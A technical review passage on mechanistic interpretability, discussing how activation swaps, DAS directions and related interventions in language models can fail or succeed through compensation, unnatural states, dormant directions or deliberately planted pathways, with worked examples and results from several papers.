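*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) shows that compensation occurs in swaps as well as when researchers disable components. Four models judged whether statements were true or false, and in each model one or two neurons had a large effect on the verdict. Replacing these neurons' activations with those from a matching statement with the opposite verdict removed 53–57% of the models' preference for the correct verdict. On average, the models still favoured their original answer, so counting changed answers could make the swap look like a failure despite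 its large effect.

Ahmad and colleagues attribute the compensation to components they call counterweights, which push against the main neurons even in an ordinary run. As a swap weakens the main signal, the opposing push weakens too, and it can eventually turn into support for the original answer. They measured 81 later components, chosen because they promote or suppress words for truth and falsity, and found that 52 were counterweights. Within the range of natural activations, each counterweight responded roughly in proportion to the change in the main neurons.

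Gong and colleagues describe the backups differently, as dormant components that become active when the main heads fail. Distinguishing a component that switches on from one that responds gradually requires swaps at several strengths, because removing a head tests only one. Ahmad and colleagues fitted a straight line to each component's response at three strengths, and the lines predicted the responses at two intermediate strengths with a median error of about 9% of the component's range. In GPT-2 Small, seven of the ten heads they could test followed such a line, and all seven were counterweights.

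The documented backup heads may not all do the same thing. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that three of them had about the same effect whether or not the main heads were working. Another, head 2 in layer 10, had an effect of 0.05 with the main heads intact and 0.31 without them. Head 2 in layer 11 normally favoured the wrong name, but it favoured the correct one without the main heads.

Compensation should also weaken swaps between two English prompts, so the within-condition ceiling already reflects much of its effect. If that ceiling is high, compensation can explain a failed French-to-English swap only if the model compensates more for French states than for English ones.

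To find the backup heads, Gong and colleagues measured how much more each head mattered after removing the three main heads. This measure ranked a randomly chosen backup head above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. When they instead removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, the figure fell to about 40%, so the method was not just detecting a general response to damage.

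They then froze the identified heads at their original outputs while disabling the main heads, and the correct name's lead fell sharply. The same check works for a swap. If inserting French states changes the English verb only when the backups are frozen, compensation was hiding the swap's effect. Researchers should freeze only the backups, since freezing every later head would also block the route by which the inserted signal normally reaches the output.

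### A model that is weak in one condition

Llama 3 8B solves 97% of multiplication problems written as Python code, 75% written in symbols and 65% written as word problems. Without the usual step of keeping only problems the model answers correctly, about a third of the activations from word problems would come from failed runs. Swapping those activations into the code version could fail to produce the right answer even if both formats use the same mechanism.

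Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, tested whether such failures come from separate mechanisms. They looked for MLP neurons in the later layers that mattered for arithmetic in all three formats. When the model solved a problem in one format but not in another, they copied these neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one. Copying from code or word problems into symbols corrected more than 97% of addition and subtraction errors and 80–85% of multiplication errors. Copying the activations of the same number of random neurons corrected almost none.

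The model could therefore use the activations on a symbolic prompt even when it had not produced the right ones from that prompt. Naganna and colleagues conclude that the formats share a circuit and that failures come from the circuit's activation state. However, the source and base prompts have the same correct answer, so a swap in the later layers may only copy the finished result. The experiment is better evidence that the model reads out answers the same way in both formats than that it computes them the same way.

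A model can also use a shared mechanism too weakly in one condition. In *Paths Not Taken*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked Llama 3.2 3B factual questions in six languages. For a question about Thailand's main religion, "religion" should become the top prediction at the final position in the middle layers, before "Buddhism" replaces it. At layer 16, a relation word like this ranked first in 43% of English prompts but only 33% of prompts in other languages.

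The researchers averaged the model's states on prompts with five solved examples and added the resulting vector to its states on prompts without examples. They used the same vector for every language and type of question. Relation words then reached the final position more often, the heads most important for English recall became more active, and the model found more correct answers. This suggests that the model can use the English mechanism in other languages but doesn't always activate it strongly enough.

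A swap into such a prompt might fail because the later steps are barely active. Repeating the swap after adding the vector or a few solved examples would test this. If the swap then works, the mechanism was already available. A control with different content is still necessary, because the vector alone improves the answers.

Keeping only prompts that the model answers correctly removes the worst cases, but a correct answer with a narrow lead over the alternatives may still come from a weakly active mechanism. Comparing prompts with similar leads in both conditions would be fairer. It also helps to check that the intervention works in the condition it was taken from. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) analyses transfer between templates only for function vectors that pass a threshold of 0.10 within their own template. This excludes vectors that fail in their own template, but the threshold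 is low, and a vector that barely passes has so little effect to begin with that a loss in another template is hard to measure.

### How much a failed swap can exclude

Even after these checks, a failure excludes only effects large enough for the experiment to detect. *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* gives an example with sums inside longer expressions, such as (a + b) × c. It added a direction that separates addition from subtraction to the state of Qwen2.5 7B to change the inner operation. The model gave the answer for the other operation in 0 of 32 cases when the change was from addition to subtraction, and in 0 of 32 for the reverse. With 32 cases, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate still extends to 10.9%, so the result excludes the 30% that the study had set in advance as a meaningful effect, but it doesn't exclude a small one.

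In this study, a zero counts as evidence only if the test could have worked. The model must answer enough of the original problems correctly, and changing the prompt itself must change the answer. The intervention must also be strong enough to affect the output without destroying correct answers when the operation stays the same. A similar experiment on Llama failed the checks that come before the intervention, so it supports no conclusion. The Qwen experiment passed, but in one direction the intervention barely affected the output, which makes that zero weaker evidence than the other. The experiment also lacked an example of a direction at the same layer that did change the operation, so the model might still represent the operation at another layer or across several positions.

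## Why a swap can succeed although the mechanism is not shared

A swap can also produce the predicted answer by a route that the model never uses on ordinary prompts. In the two-reader model, the English singular and plural are (−1, 0) and (1, 0), the French singular and plural are (0, −1) and (0, 1), and the English verb depends only on the first coordinate. Whole-state swaps from French into English therefore fail, which is the correct result. But a researcher might train a DAS direction on swaps from French into English and obtain $w = (0.924, 0.383)$.

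| English base | French source | First coordinate after the swap | Verb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singular | Plural | 0.21 | "are" |
| Singular | Singular | −0.50 | "is" |
| Plural | Singular | −0.21 | "is" |
| Plural | Plural | 0.50 | "are" |

Every swap produces the verb expected from a shared mechanism, and singular and plural sources have different effects, as the controls require. Yet French number never affects an English verb in this model's ordinary runs. The direction combines the second coordinate, which differs between French singulars and plurals, with the first, which controls the English verb. The swap measures a difference in the second coordinate and adds part of it to the first, so the swap, not the model, creates the link between them. This problem is visible in the recovery but not in the 100% accuracy, because the French plural closes only 60% of the gap between the English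 singular and plural.

### Mixing natural states

The swap in the first row produces the state (0.21, 0.50), which occurs in neither language. *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows that such states are hard to avoid. Suppose the natural states of one class fill a disc of radius $r$. Measured from the centre, the states $(r, 0)$ and $(0, r)$ lie on its edge. Combining the first coordinate of $(r, 0)$ with the second coordinate of $(0, r)$ gives $(r, r)$, which is about $1.41r$ from the centre, so it lies outside the disc.

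A swap can also produce an unnatural state whenever the set of natural states lacks some combination of its coordinates' values. Among convex shapes, only boxes with sides parallel to the axes avoid this. DAS rotates the activation first, so the box would have to line up with the rotated axes. The proof shows that some pairs of natural states must give an unnatural one, but not that most do.

Grant and colleagues also measured the effect in language models with about 7 or 8 billion parameters. Mean-difference edits, DAS swaps, and sparse autoencoders, which rebuild an activation from a small number of learned features, all produced states that differed more from natural ones than natural states differ from each other. They stress that this doesn't make the methods invalid, since an unnatural state may still affect the output in the normal way.

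### A unit that no ordinary input activates

A small network from the same paper shows how an unnatural state can mislead. It receives a state with four values and has three hidden units, each of which outputs 0 when its input is negative:

$$u_1 = \max(0,\; 0.75h_1 + 0.25h_2 + 0.5h_4 - 0.5)$$

$$u_2 = \max(0,\; h_2 - 0.5)$$

$$u_3 = \max(0,\; h_1 + h_2 - h_3 - h_4)$$

The network adds the three outputs and chooses class A if the total is above 0 and class B otherwise. Each class has two natural states. The average A state minus the average B state is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), and adding this difference to a B state should turn it into an A.

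| State | $u_1$ | $u_2$ | $u_3$ | Total | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | A |
| A: (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | A |
| B: (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| B: (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| (0, 0, 1, 0) plus the difference: (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | A |
| (0, 0, 1, 1) plus the difference: (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | A |

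Both edits succeed. With (0, 0, 1, 1), the edit works through $u_1$, which natural A states also use. With (0, 0, 1, 0), it works only through $u_3$, which is 0 for all four natural states. This unit is a hidden pathway, so the second edit's success is not evidence of how the network normally recognises an A.

Grant and colleagues suggest checking for this by moving the edited state to the nearest point between natural A states. This moves (0, 0, 1, 0) to (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0) and the total falls to 0, so they conclude that the effect came from the unnatural state. But the other edited state moves to the same point, so its total also falls to 0, even though it used no hidden pathway. The check fails because the point halfway between the two natural A states is not an A for this network.

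### Harmless differences and delayed effects

An unnatural state does not change the model's output if later layers ignore what is unusual about it. If a layer multiplies the state $h$ by a matrix $W$, any change $v$ with $Wv = 0$ leaves the result the same, because $W(h + v) = Wh$. Later layers may also use only the sign of a value. Suppose the value along the number direction is −1 for singular subjects and 1 for plural subjects in English, but −3 and 3 in French, and the verb depends only on the sign. Swapping in a French plural then gives an English sentence a value of 3, which never naturally occurs there, but the model still chooses "are" in the usual way.

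Whether a difference matters depends on the claim. The French value of 3 is compatible with the claim that both languages use this direction for number, but it would undermine a claim that they use the same values.

Some effects appear only in other contexts. Grant and colleagues extend their network with a third class, C, and a context value $c$. The scores are now

$$A = u_1 + u_2 + 0.5u_3, \qquad B = 0.25, \qquad C = u_3 + c - 1$$

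The edited state that activates $u_3$ has scores of 0.25 for A and B, and the network breaks the tie by choosing A. When $c$ is 0, class C scores −0.5, so the edit looks successful. When $c$ is 1, C scores 0.5, and the network chooses C. None of the four natural states gives C in that context, because their $u_3$ is 0, so C scores 0. A researcher who tested only $c = 0$ would miss this failure. Similarly, a swap in a language model might give the right verb in short sentences and an unrelated word in longer ones.

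### The dispute over dormant directions

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, argued that false links of this kind are probably common inside MLPs. Their simplest example is a network that copies its input $x$ to its output $y$ through three hidden values:

$$h = (x, 0, x), \qquad y = 2h_2 + h_3$$

The first value varies with the input but doesn't affect the output, so it is called disconnected. The second is always 0 but would change the output if it varied, so it is called dormant. Only the third carries information from the input to the output.

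Suppose the base input is 1, the source input is 5, and a researcher swaps along the direction halfway between the first two values, (0.71, 0.71, 0). The inputs differ by 4 in the first value, which is disconnected from the output. The swap adds 2 to each of the first two values, giving (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This matches the source's output, even though the swap did not change the third value, which normally carries the input to the output.

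They then looked for the same effect in GPT-2 Small. In the indirect-object task, the model uses a signal for which of the two names comes first. Earlier work found that the MLP in layer 8 contributes little to this task. Its hidden layer has 3,072 values and its output only 768, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the hidden layer are disconnected from the output. They trained one DAS direction inside this MLP and another in the residual stream after layer 8, and tested both on new names, objects and sentence templates.

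| What they swapped | Reduction in the correct name's lead | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| Whole hidden layer of the MLP | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

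A reduction of 100% means the correct name has, on average, lost its entire lead. The "disconnected" part of the residual stream is the part that the three main name-copying heads can't read.

Swapping only the direction in the MLP has a clear effect, but swapping the whole hidden layer slightly helps the original answer. Most of the MLP direction's effect depends on a part of it that cannot influence the output by itself. The direction in the residual stream keeps nearly all of its effect when the corresponding part is removed. Makelov and colleagues also found a direction with an even stronger effect after they replaced the MLP's weights with random numbers, so the effect doesn't require the MLP to have learned anything about the task.

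They expect many such directions because an unrelated MLP can sit between two components that pass a signal through the residual stream. The MLP reads the stream, so its hidden values will vary with the signal along some direction. Changing the hidden values along some direction will also write to the stream in the direction that the later component reads. A direction that combines these two directions in the hidden values will then appear to carry the signal.

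The same results might also occur because the MLP contains two signals that normally cancel, and the swap changes only one of them. Grant and colleagues give an example in which $y = h_1 - h_2 + 0.5h_3 + 0.5h_4$, and $h_1$ and $h_2$ are always equal before a swap. The base (1, 1, 1, 1) gives 1 and the source (3, 3, −1, −1) gives −1. Swapping only $h_2$ gives (1, 3, 1, 1) and an output of −1, the source's value, although $h_3$ and $h_4$ normally determine the result. Makelov and colleagues consider widespread cancellation unlikely, because it would require strong signals to balance almost exactly in many MLPs.

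In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion". They argue that these directions reflect how networks represent information, and that a good method should be able to find them.

The test can reject a correct explanation if it removes a vector's disconnected part without rescaling what remains. In the copying network, the third hidden value carries the signal, but its direction, (0, 0, 1), has a disconnected part, and removing that part leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). A swap along this shorter vector changes the output from 1 to only 1.8 instead of 5. Makelov and colleagues define swaps with vectors of length 1, and rescaling the vector to that length gives an output of 5. The supposedly illusory direction also gives 5 after the same steps, so the test can't distinguish the two directions in this network. Makelov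 and colleagues note that the distinction is artificial there, since rotating the hidden layer would exchange the two directions' roles.

Wu and colleagues also note that the direction in GPT-2's MLP changed only 4.2% of answers, in a model that solves 91.6% of the problems. They call this a failure to find a mechanism, not a case of finding a false one. A large reduction in the correct name's lead can also have little effect on behavior. If the name's probability falls from 50.5% to 50.25%, its lead halves but the model behaves the same. The opposing argument is that several components usually contribute to one answer, so a component that removes half of a typical lead matters even if it changes few answers alone.

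Wu and colleagues' remaining objection is to a second experiment, on factual recall in the larger GPT-2 XL. Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts, such as the locations of the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum, and tested it on the same pair. Such a direction only has to make the model return the source's answer. Wu and colleagues argue that researchers should train directions on many examples and test them on others. In the conference version of the original paper, Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024) say that the effect seems strongest when a direction overfits a small dataset. Atticus Geiger co-authored both that version and the reply.

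Makelov and colleagues assume that attention heads and MLPs are meaningful units and that only a few of them take part in any one task, while Wu and colleagues judge an explanation by whether it correctly predicts the results of interventions, whatever units it uses. The stricter standard of Makelov and colleagues is more appropriate for a shared-mechanism hypothesis, because the hypothesis is about how the model normally computes its answers in both conditions. Requiring swaps to have high accuracy would have excluded the direction in GPT-2's MLP, but not the direction in the two-reader model, where the swap succeeds every time.

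### Maps that can fit any algorithm

DAS limits the search to rotations of the activation. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) removed that limit in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, allowing the alignment map to be any reversible function. The researcher applies this function to the base and source states, swaps some of the resulting values, and reverses the function to get a new activation.

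Under fairly weak assumptions, a flexible enough map between a network's activations and an algorithm's variables can provably align any network with any algorithm. The assumptions are roughly that different inputs give different activations and that some activation exists for every possible output. The map can then identify each input from its activation, compute the algorithm's variable, and select a new activation that gives the required output, even if the network never computes that variable.

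Their experiments agree with the proof. Flexible maps reached 100% accuracy on the indirect-object task in language models with random weights, which cannot do the task. The maps also fitted the smallest trained Pythia models, which can't do it either. As training progressed, simpler maps were enough for a perfect score, so the complexity of the required map may be more informative than the score.

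The proof does not apply if the map is restricted to linear functions, but this restriction assumes that the model stores variables linearly. A linear map will miss any that are stored in other ways. There is no agreed rule for how much flexibility to allow. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, wrote that nobody had yet found a causal variable with a non-linear representation in a pretrained large language model, although examples existed in small networks. That supports starting with linear maps, but *Parasite Features* (2026) shows that some of them can link unrelated features to imitate a variable, for instance by making the subject's gender control the number of the verb. The risk is higher for maps that combine a rotation with a further linear step.

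A swap can also succeed because the researcher converts the activations before moving them between languages or formats. In the two-reader model, rotating the French plural (0, 1) by 90 degrees gives the English plural (1, 0). Swaps with this rotation work perfectly, even though no part of the model performs it. Their success shows that French states contain the subject's number in a similar arrangement, but not that the English verb can depend on it. Subtracting the difference between the two languages' average activations is a much smaller correction, because it shifts singulars and plurals by the same vector and can't by itself introduce the contrast between them.

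### Planting pathways to get a known answer

Nobody knows in advance which swaps in a real model succeed for the wrong reason, so *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (Liu and Chen, 2026) built hidden pathways into GPT-2 Small, Pythia 1.4B, Pythia 6.9B and Qwen2.5 7B. The tasks were subject-verb agreement and a gender task, in which the model continues "The king from Paris said that" with "he" or "she".

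Each planted unit responds to one direction in the input of a later MLP and activates only when the signal along that direction exceeds its highest value on any benchmark prompt. The pathways therefore leave ordinary answers unchanged but can fire during an intervention. Three types of pathway push individual neurons outside their usual ranges or add new units that are normally silent. The fourth type spreads its effect over 128 existing neurons and keeps each one within its usual range, so only the combination is unusual.

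For each of the 1,405,500 interventions in the full experiment, the researchers ran the model with the pathways on and off and compared the outputs. If the predicted answer disappeared when the pathways were off, the swap had succeeded through the wrong mechanism.

DAS often found the planted pathways. The table covers DAS trained on models with one of the three more visible types of pathway, and shows the share of its successes in which the pathways supplied more than half of the answer's lead.

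| Model | Gender | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 90–95% | 0.2–7% |
| Pythia 1.4B | 81–91% | 17–26% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 86–97% | 46–47% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 95–100% | 47–76% |

Liu and Chen attribute the low share for agreement in GPT-2 to a strong natural signal. DAS is trained only to produce the predicted output, so nothing in its training favours the normal route when another is easier. The pathways here were deliberately easy to use, and half were designed to push towards a particular answer, so these percentages don't measure how often natural models contain such pathways.

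The distance between an inserted state and natural states was a poor indicator that a swap had succeeded through the wrong mechanism. The researchers tested the distance to the nearest natural state and the distance to a flat surface fitted through the 30 nearest ones (local PCA). They scored each distance by AUROC, which here is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong-mechanism success is farther away than a randomly chosen genuine one. On the gender task, both distances scored between 0.21 and 0.46, below the 0.5 expected from guessing, so the wrong-mechanism successes were usually closer to natural states than the genuine ones. This is likely because a small change can activate a planted pathway, while the normal mechanism often needs a larger one.

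### Testing what happens after the swap

Liu and Chen propose to look at later layers instead. Their test measures how much of the answer depends on unusual activity there:

1. Run the model on ordinary prompts. For each later MLP neuron, record the range of its activations in runs that end in the same answer.
2. Perform the swap and measure how far the chosen answer leads the alternative.
3. Repeat the swap, but force every later neuron back into its recorded range, one layer at a time.
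4. Divide the loss in the lead by the model's typical lead on ordinary prompts.

If $m$ is the lead of the answer chosen after the swap, the hidden-pathway contribution (HPC) is

$$\text{HPC} = \frac{\max(0,\; m_{\text{swap}} - m_{\text{clamped}})}{m_{\text{typical}}}$$

Suppose "are" leads by 3 after the swap, "is" leads by 1 after clamping, and the typical lead is 3.5. Clamping has shifted the lead by 4, so HPC is 4/3.5, or about 1.14. The researchers treat a value above 1 as suspect.

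Clamping gives the right result on the small network with classes A and B. $u_3$ is never active in natural A states, so clamping sets it to 0 and the first edit fails. The other edit gives $u_1$ a value of 0.25, which also occurs in a natural A state, so clamping does not change it.

In the language models, the test separated wrong-mechanism successes from genuine ones with an AUROC of 0.82 to 1.00 for the three more visible types of pathway. This is partly by design, because these pathways produce the kind of activity that the test removes. When every neuron stayed within its usual range, the AUROC fell to 0.39–0.70 in the three larger models.

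A variant first moves each later layer's activity towards similar natural activity, which can also correct unusual combinations. It reached 0.73 to 0.85 on both Pythia models and on agreement in Qwen, but on gender it reached only 0.48 in Qwen and 0.57 in GPT-2. The method covers only MLP neurons at the final position, so it can miss pathways through attention or at other words. Later layers may also compensate for the clamping, which makes the lost lead an imperfect measure.

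### Suspect successes in unmodified models

Liu and Chen then applied the test to models without planted pathways. They also ran a restricted version of DAS that was not allowed to use the directions along which natural states vary most, or the direction that ordinary DAS had found. If the restricted version succeeds, the model could have a hidden pathway, or the normal signal could extend beyond the excluded directions. The table gives the share of successes with an HPC above 1.

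| Intervention | GPT-2 and Pythia | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Whole-state swap | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Mean-difference edit | at most 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary DAS | at most 0.8% | 0.0% |
| Restricted DAS on agreement, with one main direction of variation excluded | 0 of 841 (Pythia 6.9B) | 49 of 154 (32%) |

The result for Qwen depended on how many main directions were excluded. With four excluded instead of one, 47 of 155 successes (30%) were suspect, but with 32 excluded, only 2 of 55 (4%) were. All the suspect cases with one or four directions excluded came from swaps at the final token in layer 20. In these cases, the intervention pushed neurons that are active on ordinary prompts beyond their usual range. They are only candidates for a wrong mechanism, which can't be confirmed without a planted pathway. Restricted DAS succeeded in no more than 6% of Qwen's agreement cases overall.

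In the models with planted pathways, an HPC above 1 flagged 80–94% of wrong-mechanism successes for the visible types, but at most 2.6% when all neurons stayed in range. The low rates for ordinary methods are therefore reassuring about only one kind of false positive. A rate near zero is good evidence that few successes depended on neurons outside their usual ranges, but almost no evidence about whether they depended on unusual combinations of ordinary values.

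### What this means for swaps between conditions

In these tests, the prompts in each pair differed in one variable and shared the same language and template. The rate at which swaps between languages or formats succeed through the wrong mechanism has not been measured, so what follows about it is inference.

There is reason to expect a higher rate when swapping between languages or formats. Putting activations from a French prompt into an English sentence combines activity that rarely occurs together, and greater differences between prompts can also increase interaction effects. Putting activations from a multiple-choice prompt into an open question may create an even more unusual combination.

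A successful swap is also harder to explain by a hidden pathway when there are more possible answers. When a trained direction switches "is" to "are", a hidden pathway only has to push the model towards one of two words. In the whole-state translation experiments, a hidden pathway that made Llama 2 write the Chinese word for "book" after a swap from a German prompt would have to transmit the particular concept without changing the output language.

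A learned direction can also transfer between languages even if the model normally uses it in neither. If DAS trained on English sentences finds a route that ordinary prompts never use, the same route may be available when the model reads Italian. The direction would then control the verb in both languages, provided that Italian singulars and plurals also differ along it. This transfer would be evidence only of a shared way to control the output.

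Clamping could help here, but the reference prompts must be chosen carefully. If states from French sentences are swapped into an English sentence and should change its verb to "are", the natural comparison is with English sentences that have plural subjects, not with the French sentences. A researcher could also run mixed sentences such as "The clés near the cabinet". If the activations in later layers are similar for these sentences and for the swap, text can at least produce that combination of French and English activity.

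### Remedies and their limits

Training the intervention to produce more natural states can reduce the risk. Grant and colleagues add a penalty to DAS for the distance between each new state and the average natural state with the intended values. For a French plural inserted into an English sentence, the target would be the average state of an English plural. In a 7-billion-parameter model, a small penalty brought the states closer to natural ones without reducing accuracy.

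They also trained DAS on made-up data with a version of this penalty alone and compared it with ordinary DAS. The distance from natural states fell from 0.032 to 0.007, and accuracy was slightly higher. The resulting alignments also worked better on classes from outside the training range. But the planted pathways showed that a state close to natural ones can still activate a hidden pathway.

Liu and Chen penalise unusual activity in later layers during DAS training. On the gender task in GPT-2, the penalty reduced the share of DAS successes that ran mainly through visible planted pathways from at least 98.5% to less than 5%. The success rate fell only from 94–98% to 87–89%, so DAS could find the normal mechanism when training penalised the shortcut. The penalty did not fix restricted DAS, whose remaining successes on this task still came almost entirely from the planted pathways. Liu and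 Chen tested the penalty only on GPT-2.

Another check is whether a direction still works in new contexts, with different nouns, longer sentences and other templates. This also guards against overfitting to vocabulary. Researchers should record every likely answer, because comparing only two would hide an effect like the switch to class C. Testing new contexts can expose a false mechanism but can't rule one out, since nobody can test every context. The direction in GPT-2's MLP kept its effect on new names and templates.

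It also helps to compare a learned direction with the signal that later components read. Makelov and colleagues calculated which direction in the residual stream most strongly shifts the attention of the name-copying heads from one name to the other. This direction had a cosine similarity of 0.78 with the one DAS learned in the residual stream, compared with about 0.03 for random directions. They recommend using DAS in the residual stream because everything that earlier layers contribute at a token position passes through it, so no signal can bypass the swap, as it can when the swap is made in an MLP.

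Whole-state swaps involve no training, so no search can combine a disconnected direction with a dormant one. They correctly fail in the two-reader model, where the trained direction succeeds, and they produced no suspect successes in the unmodified models. A method without training can still give misleading results. The edit that activated $u_3$ used only a difference between two averages, and a whole French state that is natural in its own sentence may be unnatural among English words.
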